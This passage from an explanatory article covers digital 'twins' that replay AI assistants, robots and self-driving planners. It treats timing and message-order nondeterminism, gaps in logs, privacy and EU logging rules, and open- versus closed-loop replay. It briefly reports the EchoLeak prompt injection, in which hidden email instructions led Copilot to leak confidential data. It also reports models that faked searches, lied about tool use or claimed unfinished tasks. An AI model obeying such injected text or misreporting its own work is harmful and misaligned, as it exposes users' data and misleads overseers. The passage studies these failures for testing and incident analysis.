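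The method makes a twin harder to build, because past delays affect future movements. The length of the next computation can't be known in advance, so the software uses the longest of its recent delays as an estimate and fixes the actions due to run in that time. Two copies with the same image, weights and random draws can therefore produce different movements if one of them has just had a slow network connection.

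### Messages arrive in a different order

A car or robot usually runs many programs at once that send each other messages. Many of these machines use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) to carry the messages. By default, ROS 2 doesn't guarantee the order in which a program handles messages from different senders.

*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that finds objects in camera images and a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the detector's latest results. In one run, the planner has the results from image 3 at 40 milliseconds. In another, the detector runs slightly slower, so the planner has to use the results from image 2. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, engineers may have to repeat the test many times to see it again.

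In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of messages varies between runs. They ran a benchmark of 24 programs, arranged like the open-source driving system Autoware, 20 times for a minute each. Its planner receives messages from six other programs, which makes 15 pairs. For 12 pairs, the share of planning intervals in which a given message came first shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the message that usually came first in one run usually came later in another.

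The time from laser scan to control signal varied too. After the first five seconds of each run, it averaged 2.8 milliseconds in the fastest run and 87.4 in the slowest. The scanner and the planner each work on a 100-millisecond timer, which starts when its program finishes loading. A scan that arrives just before the planner's timer goes off hardly waits, but one that arrives just after waits almost 100 milliseconds, as do most of the later scans in that run. Restarting a twin could therefore change its delay by about 85 milliseconds, in which time a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 1.7 metres. The benchmark does dummy arithmetic in place of real driving calculations, so it can't show how often a different order would change what a car does.

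The problem has also occurred in real driving software. Autoware.Auto sends the car's gear and velocity as separate messages. *Xronos* (2022) found that such messages sometimes reached the planner out of order, and that this happened more often when the system was flooded with messages. A test on a lightly loaded computer could therefore miss an ordering fault that appears in the car under heavier load.

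Replaying a recording doesn't remove the variation, because the programs' timing relative to each other can still change between runs. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) played one recording of laser scans 100 times on each of several processors, through a program that works out a vehicle's path from the scans. The error in the path was the same every time on one desktop processor but varied from run to run on two others. On a small ARM processor, the program couldn't keep up with the scans, and its path estimate went badly wrong. The program's queue held only one scan, so a processor that fell behind would miss some of them.

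One remedy is to fix the order in advance. Huang and colleagues make every program read its inputs and release its outputs at set times, however long the calculation takes. Teper and colleagues run ROS 2 programs under Lingua Franca, a coordination language that gives every message a logical timestamp and handles messages in timestamp order. In their benchmark, the order was the same in all 20 runs, and the average delay stayed between 100.8 and 100.9 milliseconds. That delay was longer than in the slowest ordinary run, so the system acted on older data.

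### A deadline cuts the answer short

Some programs improve an answer step by step and have to hand over whatever they have when time runs out. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a planner of this kind from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. It makes a new plan ten times a second by searching for the path that best satisfies a set of driving rules. After 90 milliseconds of computing, the search stops and returns its best path so far. In simulated driving, the median search took 28 milliseconds and the longest 104. (The limit applied to processor time, which can be shorter than the time on the clock.)

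Most searches finished well within the time limit, so a twin on a processor half as fast would usually produce the same plan. But any search that needed more than 45 milliseconds on the original processor would run out of time on the slower one and return a cruder plan. A twin on a faster processor would finish searches that the live system had cut short. In both cases, the plans would differ mainly on the problems that took longest to solve, which may well include the situations engineers most want to study.

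A model's computing time can show that a system is too slow but not that it is fast enough, because it excludes the time taken to move data into and out of the model. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a field test of DriveVA, a driving model that had to deliver each plan within 1.2 seconds. The model's median computing time met the deadline, but at least one plan in 20 was late when the time to get images to the model and plans to the controller was included.

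The shop's assistant can have deadlines too. Suppose its software allows two seconds to look up an order, and on a busy afternoon the database takes three. The model receives an error message instead of the order and refuses the refund. If the twin looks up the same order in a copy of the database that nobody else is using, it gets the order in time and may grant the refund.

### Motors and steering respond late

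A command can arrive on time and still take effect late, because motors and steering need time to move. In the DrivingBench car, the steering motor turned the wheel only after the car had started rolling. The motor took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90 per cent of a steering change when the car was already moving, and 4.0 seconds from a standstill.

Slow answers also delayed the steering, which lagged more when the car was at rest. Every command expired after a set time, and the car then braked. Fable never sent a new command before the old one expired, so the car kept stopping while Fable worked out its next move, and then had to steer from rest. A twin that received Fable's commands sooner would have kept the car rolling and steered more quickly, so the error from leaving out the computing delay would have been larger than the delay itself.

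Engineers can put this kind of lag into a simulator by measuring it on the real machine. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. In a simple simulator, joints respond instantly. ANYmal's joints contain springs, and several layers of hardware and software delay their commands, so their response is very hard to derive from physics. The team trained a small neural network on data from the real robot to predict the force each joint would produce after a given command. They added the network to the simulator, trained a walking controller there and transferred it to the robot. In running tests, the robot's average speed was within 2.2 per cent of the commanded speed, only slightly worse than in simulation. That result depends on the whole simulator, so it doesn't show how much modelling the delays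 contributed.

### A twin that waits for the model

A twin that pauses its simulated world until the model answers removes the delay it should reproduce. Two planners that give identical commands get identical scores, even if one takes 50 milliseconds and the other takes a second. The deterministic replay in RSLCPP has the same drawback. Its simulated clock advances only when every program has finished its current work, so the results were identical on every processor, including the ARM one that had failed under ordinary ROS 2. Engineers who saw only these results would not know that a robot with that processor would lose its way.

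Letting the simulator run freely doesn't solve the problem, because the delay would then depend on the twin's computer. Engineers can instead measure the delay on the live system and add it to the simulation. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) keeps the CARLA simulator in step with the planner for stability, and holds the previous command for as many frames as the real computation would have taken. If the simulator moves in steps of 50 milliseconds and the live planner needs 170, the previous command stays in place for four steps. The twin's computer can then take a minute over each decision without affecting the result. Sagmeister and colleagues similarly delay each message by a chosen time on the simulated clock, so their runs include the delay and stay repeatable.

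A twin that delays every decision by the average amount can miss failures caused by occasional long delays. Suppose a self-driving car's planner answers in 50 milliseconds nine times out of ten and in 550 milliseconds the tenth time. The average is 100 milliseconds, so at 20 metres per second a twin with that fixed delay always travels 2 metres before acting. The real car usually travels 1 metre but occasionally 11, and the longer delay might cause a crash. A better method is to record the delay of each decision, from sensor to actuator, and apply it to the same decision in the twin, since slow computations may cluster in complicated scenes. The simulated world also has to respond to the late command, which recorded traffic cannot do.

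A twin built only to study delay can be crude in other ways. The simulator in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a paper on robots navigating city streets, uses a few equations for how the robot moves and turns, with no images or physics engine. It can test many delays over hundreds of simulated trips in minutes, but without images it can't test whether the robot recognises pedestrians.

### Where timing matters little

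In a single exchange with a chatbot, the information the model needs does not change while it writes. Black and colleagues observe that slow generation annoys a chatbot's user, whereas a slow robot might spill hot coffee in someone's lap. If a customer asks the shop's assistant for the shop's opening hours, the answer is equally correct after two seconds or twenty. A twin used for such questions can ignore response time, although heavy traffic may still affect the wording by changing the batch size.

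Timing can also matter in longer conversations, as it did with the Claude Code bug triggered by an hour of inactivity. Short gaps can matter too. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a few seconds later writes, "Actually, I'll keep it." If looking up the order takes one second, the assistant may already have issued the refund when the second message arrives. If it takes five seconds, the assistant may read both messages before it acts.

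## What do the logs leave out?

The shop's engineers can give the twin only what the live system recorded, so "the same inputs" means the same recorded inputs. Somebody decided in advance which values to save, where in the software to save them and how long to keep them.

Suppose the assistant refused a refund on 3 March and the customer complains on 20 May. The log may omit the policy passages that the assistant's search returned. It may contain the customer's original message but not the version the assistant read, which the software had shortened to fit a length limit. The whole conversation may be missing if the shop saves only one in ten, deletes everything after 30 days, or offers a private mode that saves nothing. Engineers are more likely to overlook a missing field than a missing conversation, because they can still run the twin without the field and get a plausible answer.

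### Values saved at the wrong point

Many programs log a customer's message when it arrives and the reply when it leaves. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "interaction log" for this record of what a person could observe. A runtime trace also holds each tool call, its result, and the instruction files the system loaded. With only an interaction log, the shop's engineers would know that the assistant refused the refund, but not that its search had returned someone else's order.

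A runtime trace can still record the wrong value. Suppose the shop's program sets the temperature to 0, but the library that sends the request drops the setting because the model doesn't accept it. The log then shows temperature 0 for a reply that the model sampled at random. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore recommends recording both the settings the program requested and those sent to the provider.

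Chawla and Koul's recorder deliberately removes secrets before it stores anything. It saves each step's inputs and outputs but not what happens during the step, so a step that reads a clock or a database depends on information the record doesn't contain.

### What a rerun of one reply needs

| What to record | What engineers can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, after the software has added the template, date, saved notes and search results | Give the twin the text that the model read |
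| The versions of the model and the software around it | Tell whether an update caused the difference |
| The settings, as the provider received them | Match the temperature, reasoning effort or length limit |
| The random seed, and how many draws the program had already made | Repeat a reply that the model sampled at random |
| The route: which model, server and type of chip answered | Find a fault that affected only some servers |
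| The batch sizes and number format | Repeat the arithmetic bit for bit |
| The tool calls and their results | Show the model the order or policy as it stood that day |
| The times of messages, tool calls and replies | Reproduce a timeout, or a bug that a long pause triggered |

If the shop can add only one of these to its log, the exact prompt is usually the best choice, because missing text tends to change a decision more than rounding does. *Replayable Financial Agents* adds the parser, the code that turns the model's text into an action, to the list. A new version of the parser could turn the same text into a different action.

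Knowing the model's version helps only while the provider still offers that version. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. The recorder's "exact" replay mode checks whether the record has a seed for every call and a fixed description of the software environment, but it doesn't run anything. Engineers can inspect the record whether or not it passes this check.

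*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that people can trace why a process accepted a result without reproducing the model's tokens. They need records of the starting state, the documents and outside calls involved, the check that the result passed, and the state that followed. An organization that only has to explain its decisions can keep fewer records than one that wants to rerun them.

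An agent's log also has to show which steps depended on which. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that a list of recorded values doesn't reveal this, so its recorder builds a graph of the dependencies and keeps the sequence of events. Suppose one agent looks up a customer's order while another searches the policy, and a third decides on the refund. If the lookup returned the wrong item, the engineers need to know whether the third agent had that result when it decided.

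Few existing log formats record enough to rerun an agent. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared several and found none that kept the structured content needed to resend an agent's requests word for word. The team released 10,056 recorded sessions that include this content, with about 24 model calls each and the complete messages, tool definitions, settings and times for every call. Even these records don't show which agent was working for which, so the replay software has to infer dependencies from content and timing. The sessions come from benchmarks, so the team could publish them without exposing customers' conversations.

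*AgentReplay* (2026) describes a more detailed record that includes the exact tokens, how long each tool took, and which experts a mixture-of-experts model used. The record is meant for comparing the speed of serving systems on identical work. The replay follows the recorded steps without having the agent choose again, so it can't show whether the agent would have chosen differently.

### An older lesson from prediction systems

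Engineers who build prediction systems have long had to deal with incomplete logs. These systems use features of each case, like the number of comments on a video, to predict something, such as whether a user will click. Engineers later train new models on the old cases. If they saved only which video the user saw, they have to look up the number of comments again, and it may have changed by then. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, lists this among the causes of training-serving skew, a difference between how a model performs in training and in service.

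Google advises saving the features when the live system uses them. When the YouTube home page started doing this, its quality improved significantly and its code became simpler. A team that can't save the features for every case can save them for a small fraction and compare the saved values with recomputed ones. Google reports that the results sometimes surprised its teams.

The shop would have the same problem if its assistant considered how many refunds a customer had claimed. Suppose the count was two on 3 March and six by 20 May. Engineers who look it up in May will give the twin a six, which could turn an approval into a refusal. Daily copies of the table would give a more accurate count but would still miss a claim made earlier on the day of the conversation.

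Google also says that a model should give exactly the same result for the same example in training and in service, and that a discrepancy probably means an engineering error. That test is too strict for a language model's replies, which rounding can change, but it works for prompts. If the engineers rebuild a prompt from its parts and it differs from the saved one by even one character, they rebuilt it incorrectly.

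### Logs that keep only some conversations

A busy service may not have room to keep every conversation. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests and refuses 100. It saves every refusal but only one approval in ten, which leaves 100 refusals and 90 approvals. Anyone who replayed this log without knowing the sampling rule would think that the assistant refuses 53 per cent of requests rather than 10 per cent. Google's remedy is to weight each record by one divided by its chance of being saved. Each approval then counts ten times, which brings the refusal rate back to 10 per cent, but weighting can't restore a kind of conversation that the shop never saves.

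Deletion can distort a log in a similar way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under such a rule, most of the records left from a year ago show misuse. Engineers would learn little about ordinary customers from a twin that replayed them.

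Sampling also misses rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the company's tests of new models on recorded conversations, reports that the tests are limited to behaviour that occurs about once in 200,000 messages or more often. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a case.

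### The conversations OpenAI left out

The full study behind that summary, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. It also left out conversations with attached files, because the team's software couldn't process them.

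These exclusions remove whole types of work. If a lawyer uploads a contract to a company account and asks for a summary, the conversation would be excluded both because the lawyer is an Enterprise user and because it has an attachment. If the new model were unusually prone to inventing clauses in uploaded contracts, the simulation would include no conversations that could reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. After release, they checked their forecasts against traffic filtered the same way, so their published error figures don't include any error caused by the exclusions.

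OpenAI had also automatically removed identifying information from the remaining conversations, so they differed slightly from what the original model had read. Usually that would make little difference. But suppose the shop's assistant refused a refund because the name on the order didn't match the customer's. If the shop's privacy software replaces both names with the same placeholder, the twin's input no longer contains the mismatch that led to the refusal.

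For a separate test on Codex, the team used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. It sampled them evenly, but only from runs for which it had the complete state of the code. Runs that are hard to restore may involve more outside systems, in which case the test would have been easier than the real work.

### A public substitute for private logs

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use even the filtered conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could be used instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes WildChat as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed.

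The team picked 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. An AI grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour, and the team compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. If the true rate of a behaviour is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or 4 in 100,000, and one that is off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 18 or 6.

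With an error of that size, WildChat is still useful for telling common failures from rare ones, but less useful for comparing similar models. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. WildChat did reveal a new fault in GPT-5.1, where the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The fault appeared at a similar rate in real use, even though the people in WildChat had been talking to much older models.

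The public data was least accurate at predicting agent behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. With two more models included, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a greeting. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat came from users of OpenAI's older models, so WildChat may predict other companies' models less well.

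Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it acts. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the categories that depend on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0 with their larger set of models. But for one category, concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident wrong answer can't tell whether the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

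### Privacy and reproducibility

The exact prompt is the most useful thing to save, but it is often also the most intrusive, because it can include notes from earlier conversations, the customer's order history and passages from documents about other people. A customer who typed one line about a kettle may not expect the shop to store all of that for months. Stored records can also leak, and if a company promises that a chat is temporary, it has to delete the record.

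Deletion can hurt the same customer, though. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund and the shop has kept no record, neither side can show what happened. Limits on who may read conversations can also slow the diagnosis of faults, as Anthropic's privacy controls did with its 2025 faults.

Much of the information needed for a rerun isn't personal. Software versions, settings, seeds, chip types and batch sizes reveal almost nothing about a customer, so a company can keep them for years. The conflict with privacy is mainly over prompts, tool results, replies and reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the model version, non-sensitive runtime details and redacted logs. Under their proposal, developers would keep the complete logs for a limited time, or longer if an investigation began.

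Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer where an agent could do more harm, such as when it can spend a user's money. Investigators are most likely to need evidence in these cases, but the records kept longest would then include some of the most sensitive. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and propose strict limits on who can get such an agreement.

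### What investigators and the law ask for

Proposals to log agents' activity for investigators go back at least to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which suggested combining the logs of several agents to study how a malfunction might spread between them. Ezell and colleagues also listed what each kind of record could explain. They want separate logs for the model and for the filters and other code around it, since any of these can cause an incident. They also want developers to keep change logs and to record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An agent's own log can miss such details. If an agent works through a web browser, a log made up of screenshots may not show that someone agreed to a site's data policy in an earlier session.

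Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. To judge the fix, they would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after it.

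The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* adds that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't generally specify which data to record.

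None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the listed fields, so a shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Technical standards could eventually add detail on what to log, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

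Remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database, is the only use for which Article 12 lists in detail the minimum that logs must record. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to include the input when the search finds no match. So if the system fails to recognise someone it should have, investigators may have no image to give a twin.

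## What happens when actions change the next input?

Even a complete log records only what followed the live system's own actions. In the shop's recorded conversation, the assistant refused the refund and the customer wrote back, "But I sent you the receipt this morning." If the twin grants the refund, the engineers have no suitable next message to give it, because the customer was replying to a refusal. A twin that receives the message anyway may apologise for a refusal it never made, or look for a second order to refund.

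### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, every input comes from the recording. The engineers note how the twin responds to the first input, then give it the second regardless of that response. In a closed-loop test, the twin's action affects what it receives next, as it would in the live service. The test therefore needs something to produce that next input, such as a copy of the shop's database or a simulated customer.

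Write s_t for the state of the world at step t and a_t for the action the system takes. The world then moves to

s_(t+1) = g(s_t, a_t)

where g stands for everything that responds: customers, databases, other drivers. The recording holds the inputs that came from the live system's actions. They remain valid for the twin as long as its actions are the same, or differ only in ways that don't affect the world. If both systems refuse the refund in slightly different words, the customer would probably have sent much the same reply. After the first difference that matters, the recording describes a conversation the twin isn't having.

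If the twin first departs from a 20-step recording at step 6, the comparison is fair up to and including step 6. Open-loop results from steps 7 to 20 still show what the twin would do if it took over from the live system at each step, but not what would have happened if the twin had been in control from the start.

### How a small difference grows

A car travelling one degree off course at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. An open-loop test puts the car back on its recorded path before each decision, so the error never adds up. In a closed loop, if nothing corrects the error, the car is 1.4 metres off its path after 4 seconds and 4.2 metres off, more than the width of a lane, after 12.

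Being off the path can also cause new mistakes, because the system then faces situations it handles less reliably. Suppose a twin has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, an open-loop test would find 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on average. In a closed loop, the chance that the twin has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up to about 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps. For a small error rate p and a run of T steps, the total is roughly pT²/2, so a run twice as long has about four times as many mistakes.

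Most systems do better than this worst case because they can correct themselves, though often only partly. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a test system that turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes and renders what a car's cameras and laser scanner would pick up from a new position. They started UniAD, a planner that drives from camera images, at several distances from the recorded path. Its driving score fell from 0.52 on the path to 0.43 at one metre away, 0.29 at two metres and 0.25 at three. UniAD detected other road users almost as well at three metres as on the path, so poorer detection doesn't explain the drop. In one episode that started three metres off, it steered back towards the route, then took a turn too wide and left the road.

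A coding agent and its twin can diverge over a choice as trivial as a file name, even if they are writing the same program. If the original agent called a new file "helpers" and the twin calls it "utils", the recording has no result for the twin's next command, which opens "utils".

### Actions the live system never took

The missing reply is a counterfactual, the reply that would have come if the assistant had acted differently. More detailed logging of the same conversation can't supply it, but data from many conversations can sometimes show what would happen on average. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data collected under one way of making decisions to estimate the results of another. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses causal inference to predict the effects of changing a learning system, with ad placement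 on Microsoft's search engine Bing as the example.

The simplest method reweights the old records. Let p be the probability that the live system would take the action it took in a given case, q the probability that the twin would take that action, and r the outcome. With n records, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ r × (q / p)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 borderline refund requests, the live assistant approves 20 per cent at random and refuses the other 80 per cent. Within a month, 140 of the 200 customers it approved and 240 of the 800 it refused shop there again. The twin would approve 60 per cent of the requests. Dividing the twin's rates by the live assistant's gives each approval a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each refusal a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated share of customers who would shop again under the twin is then (140 × 3 + 240 × 0.5)/1,000, or 54 per cent.

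Reweighting works only if the live system had some chance of taking every action the twin might take. If an assistant always refuses a certain kind of request, the log contains no approvals to reweight, however many conversations the shop saves. Greedy decoding tends to cause this problem because it removes the random choices that would have put other actions in the log.

The log must also contain whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, the assistant may have seen which customers were regulars and approved their refunds more often. Those customers might have come back anyway, and an engineer whose log doesn't show who was a regular would overestimate the refunds' effect on whether customers returned.

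Reweighting is also less reliable for long runs because the weights multiply. If the twin is three times as likely as the live system to take the recorded action at each of ten decisions, that conversation gets a weight of 3^10, or 59,049, and can dominate the average. Reweighting also gives only an average, so the shop can't use it to learn what a particular customer would have written after a refund.

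### Recorded cars that can't brake

Li and colleagues measured how much replay distorts the results of driving tests. They ran each of four planners three times in each of 55 recorded scenes, for up to 12 seconds at a time. Each episode had two versions, one in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and one in which they could react to the test car. Four runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 matched pairs.

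With replayed traffic, 39 to 47 per cent of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Li and colleagues blamed the planner unless its car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. By that rule, most of the collisions weren't the planner's fault, and 98 per cent of those were rear-end crashes. In a typical episode, UniAD drove more slowly than the human driver in the recording, and the car behind kept to its recorded speed and hit UniAD's car after 5.75 seconds. When the car behind could react, it braked, and the episode ran to its time limit.

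Sudden stops by the test cars rarely provoked these crashes. Only 6 per cent of the crashes happened within two seconds after the test car braked harder than 4 metres per second squared.

In the reactive version, each vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another:

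acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car in front, and s* the desired gap. Li and colleagues set a, the maximum acceleration, to 2 metres per second squared. The desired gap is 2.5 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.2 seconds, plus an allowance for how fast it is closing in on the car in front. If a car is travelling at its desired speed of 10 metres per second and the test car 15 metres ahead slows to 8 metres per second, the desired gap is about 18.6 metres. The formula then gives an acceleration of about −3.1 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking.

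With reactive traffic instead of replay, the collisions that weren't the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Those that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but that could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. These figures therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that replay under-counts the collisions planners cause. The four planners finished in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate. Replay therefore distorted the causes of collisions much more than the ranking of the planners.

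The drop from 195 crashes to 9 is good evidence that those crashes happened because the recorded cars couldn't respond. But it's weak evidence of how often real drivers would have hit the test car, because the simulated drivers follow a formula for keeping a safe distance, which will produce few rear-end crashes. They also never change lanes, and Li and colleagues didn't compare them with real drivers.

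Replacing the original traffic with three simple cars changed whether a collision occurred in about half the episodes, compared with 5 to 6 per cent when rerunning the same set-up. UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59, but the road was also emptier, so some of that rise was unrelated to how the cars reacted.

Reactive traffic can also make results worse. *REINS* (2026) tested its driving planner on recorded highway traffic, first with the other cars replaying their recorded paths, then with those within 50 metres reacting once an interaction began. The planner's collision rate rose from 6.1 to 6.9 per cent, and its strongest rival's rose from 12.8 to 15.4 per cent. Perhaps some cars that drove on and left a gap in the replay slowed down and stayed in the way when they could react.

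### Learning how other drivers react

A model trained on recorded traffic might react more naturally than a formula. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models in 2,636 scenes where the test car leaves its recorded path. Replay led to a collision with the test car in 83 per cent of the scenes. That figure is high because the team picked scenes in which other drivers needed to respond, so it shouldn't be compared with AETHER's 39 to 47 per cent. Under replay, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scene were at fault for hitting the test car, compared with about 0.14 for the four best models.

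Three of those models reproduced recordings very well. When they controlled every car in the scene, including the test car, they caused about 0.01 such collisions per scene. When the test car moved independently, they caused more than ten times as many. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model in control of every car can make them avoid each other. It can't do this when a twin drives one of the cars. Anyone choosing simulated traffic for a twin should therefore test it against a car that behaves unexpectedly rather than rely on how well it matches the log.

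The benchmark is also limited because its test car follows a path that the team fixed beforehand, so it never reacts to the other cars, even though they react to it. In a twin, the test car and the other cars would affect each other.

### The camera's view also has to change

A planner that drives from images needs new ones as soon as it leaves the recorded path. The original cameras may have captured only the back of a parked van, but the twin needs an image of the van's side if it approaches from another angle.

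*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can affect a result. An image-based planner met one other car in nine reconstructed scenes. The other car cut in, approached head-on or stood still facing the planner, with two variations of each, for a total of 54 runs. When the software drew the other car from the recorded images alone, the planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs. When a generative model filled in the sides the cameras had not recorded, the planner avoided a collision in 34 of 54. The planner, the background and the rules for the other car's movement were the same in both cases.

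An engineer who had seen only the first set of runs would have concluded that the planner was dangerous. Nobody drove the 54 encounters in reality, so the second set may be wrong too, but at least 22 of the outcomes depended on how the software drew a car.

Li and colleagues deal with this by trusting the picture only at steps where the car is within two or three metres of its recorded path, depending on the planner, and pointing within ten degrees of the recorded direction. They based the distance limit on how far a planner could stray before its detection of road users fell below 90 per cent of its usual accuracy. Under reactive traffic, 64 per cent of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened at trusted steps. The other 36 per cent might be due to bad driving or a bad picture.

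### Can an open-loop score predict closed-loop driving?

Closed-loop tests are slow and need a simulator, so open-loop scores would be a convenient substitute if they predicted closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested both ways. Whether open-loop scores predicted closed-loop results depended on which open-loop score was used.

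The traditional score is the distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. Across seven planners, this score did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst closed-loop score. A planner can clip a kerb even if it stays close to the human path on average, and a planner that takes a different path can be just as safe.

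NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, checks a four-second plan for collisions, driving off the road and lack of progress, while the other cars follow their recordings. It ranked eight planners in a similar order to Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the two tests ordered three of the 28 pairs of planners differently.

Two of those three pairs involved SafeDrive, a cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but Bench2Drive also penalises driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that being slightly slow has little effect over four seconds but could build up on a longer route, where the car misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. They offer this "snowball effect" as a possible explanation, which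 their data can't confirm. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, similarly notes that an open-loop replay can't reveal a trade-off between safety and progress, because how far the car gets is already fixed in the log.

Eight planners is a small sample, and they differ in sensors and network size as well as in how they plan. A planner's Bench2Drive score can also vary by about five points between runs. Still, an open-loop score based on collisions and progress seems good enough to separate strong planners from weak ones. The score can't show how a particular planner would have handled a particular drive, which engineers usually want from a twin. Bench2Drive is also a simulation, so an open-loop score that matches its results may not match performance on real roads.

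### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent constantly changes its own next input. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again, and may use its tools hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI wanted to know how unreleased models would behave in its employees' past Codex sessions, but rebuilding every outside system as it stood during a session was often impractical. Letting an untested model act on the real systems could have caused the damage the test was meant to predict, such as a leak of confidential data.

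Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issued a command, this simulator wrote the response that the real tool might have given. For the roughly 120,000 recorded sessions, or trajectories, they gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new agent issues a command that the old one issued, the simulator can return the recorded result. For a similar command, it can adapt one. It can also repeat temporary faults, such as a service that was down, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
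- **The matching codebase.** The simulator has a copy of the code as it was at the time, including files that nobody had yet added to version control. It can run many commands there and return the real output.
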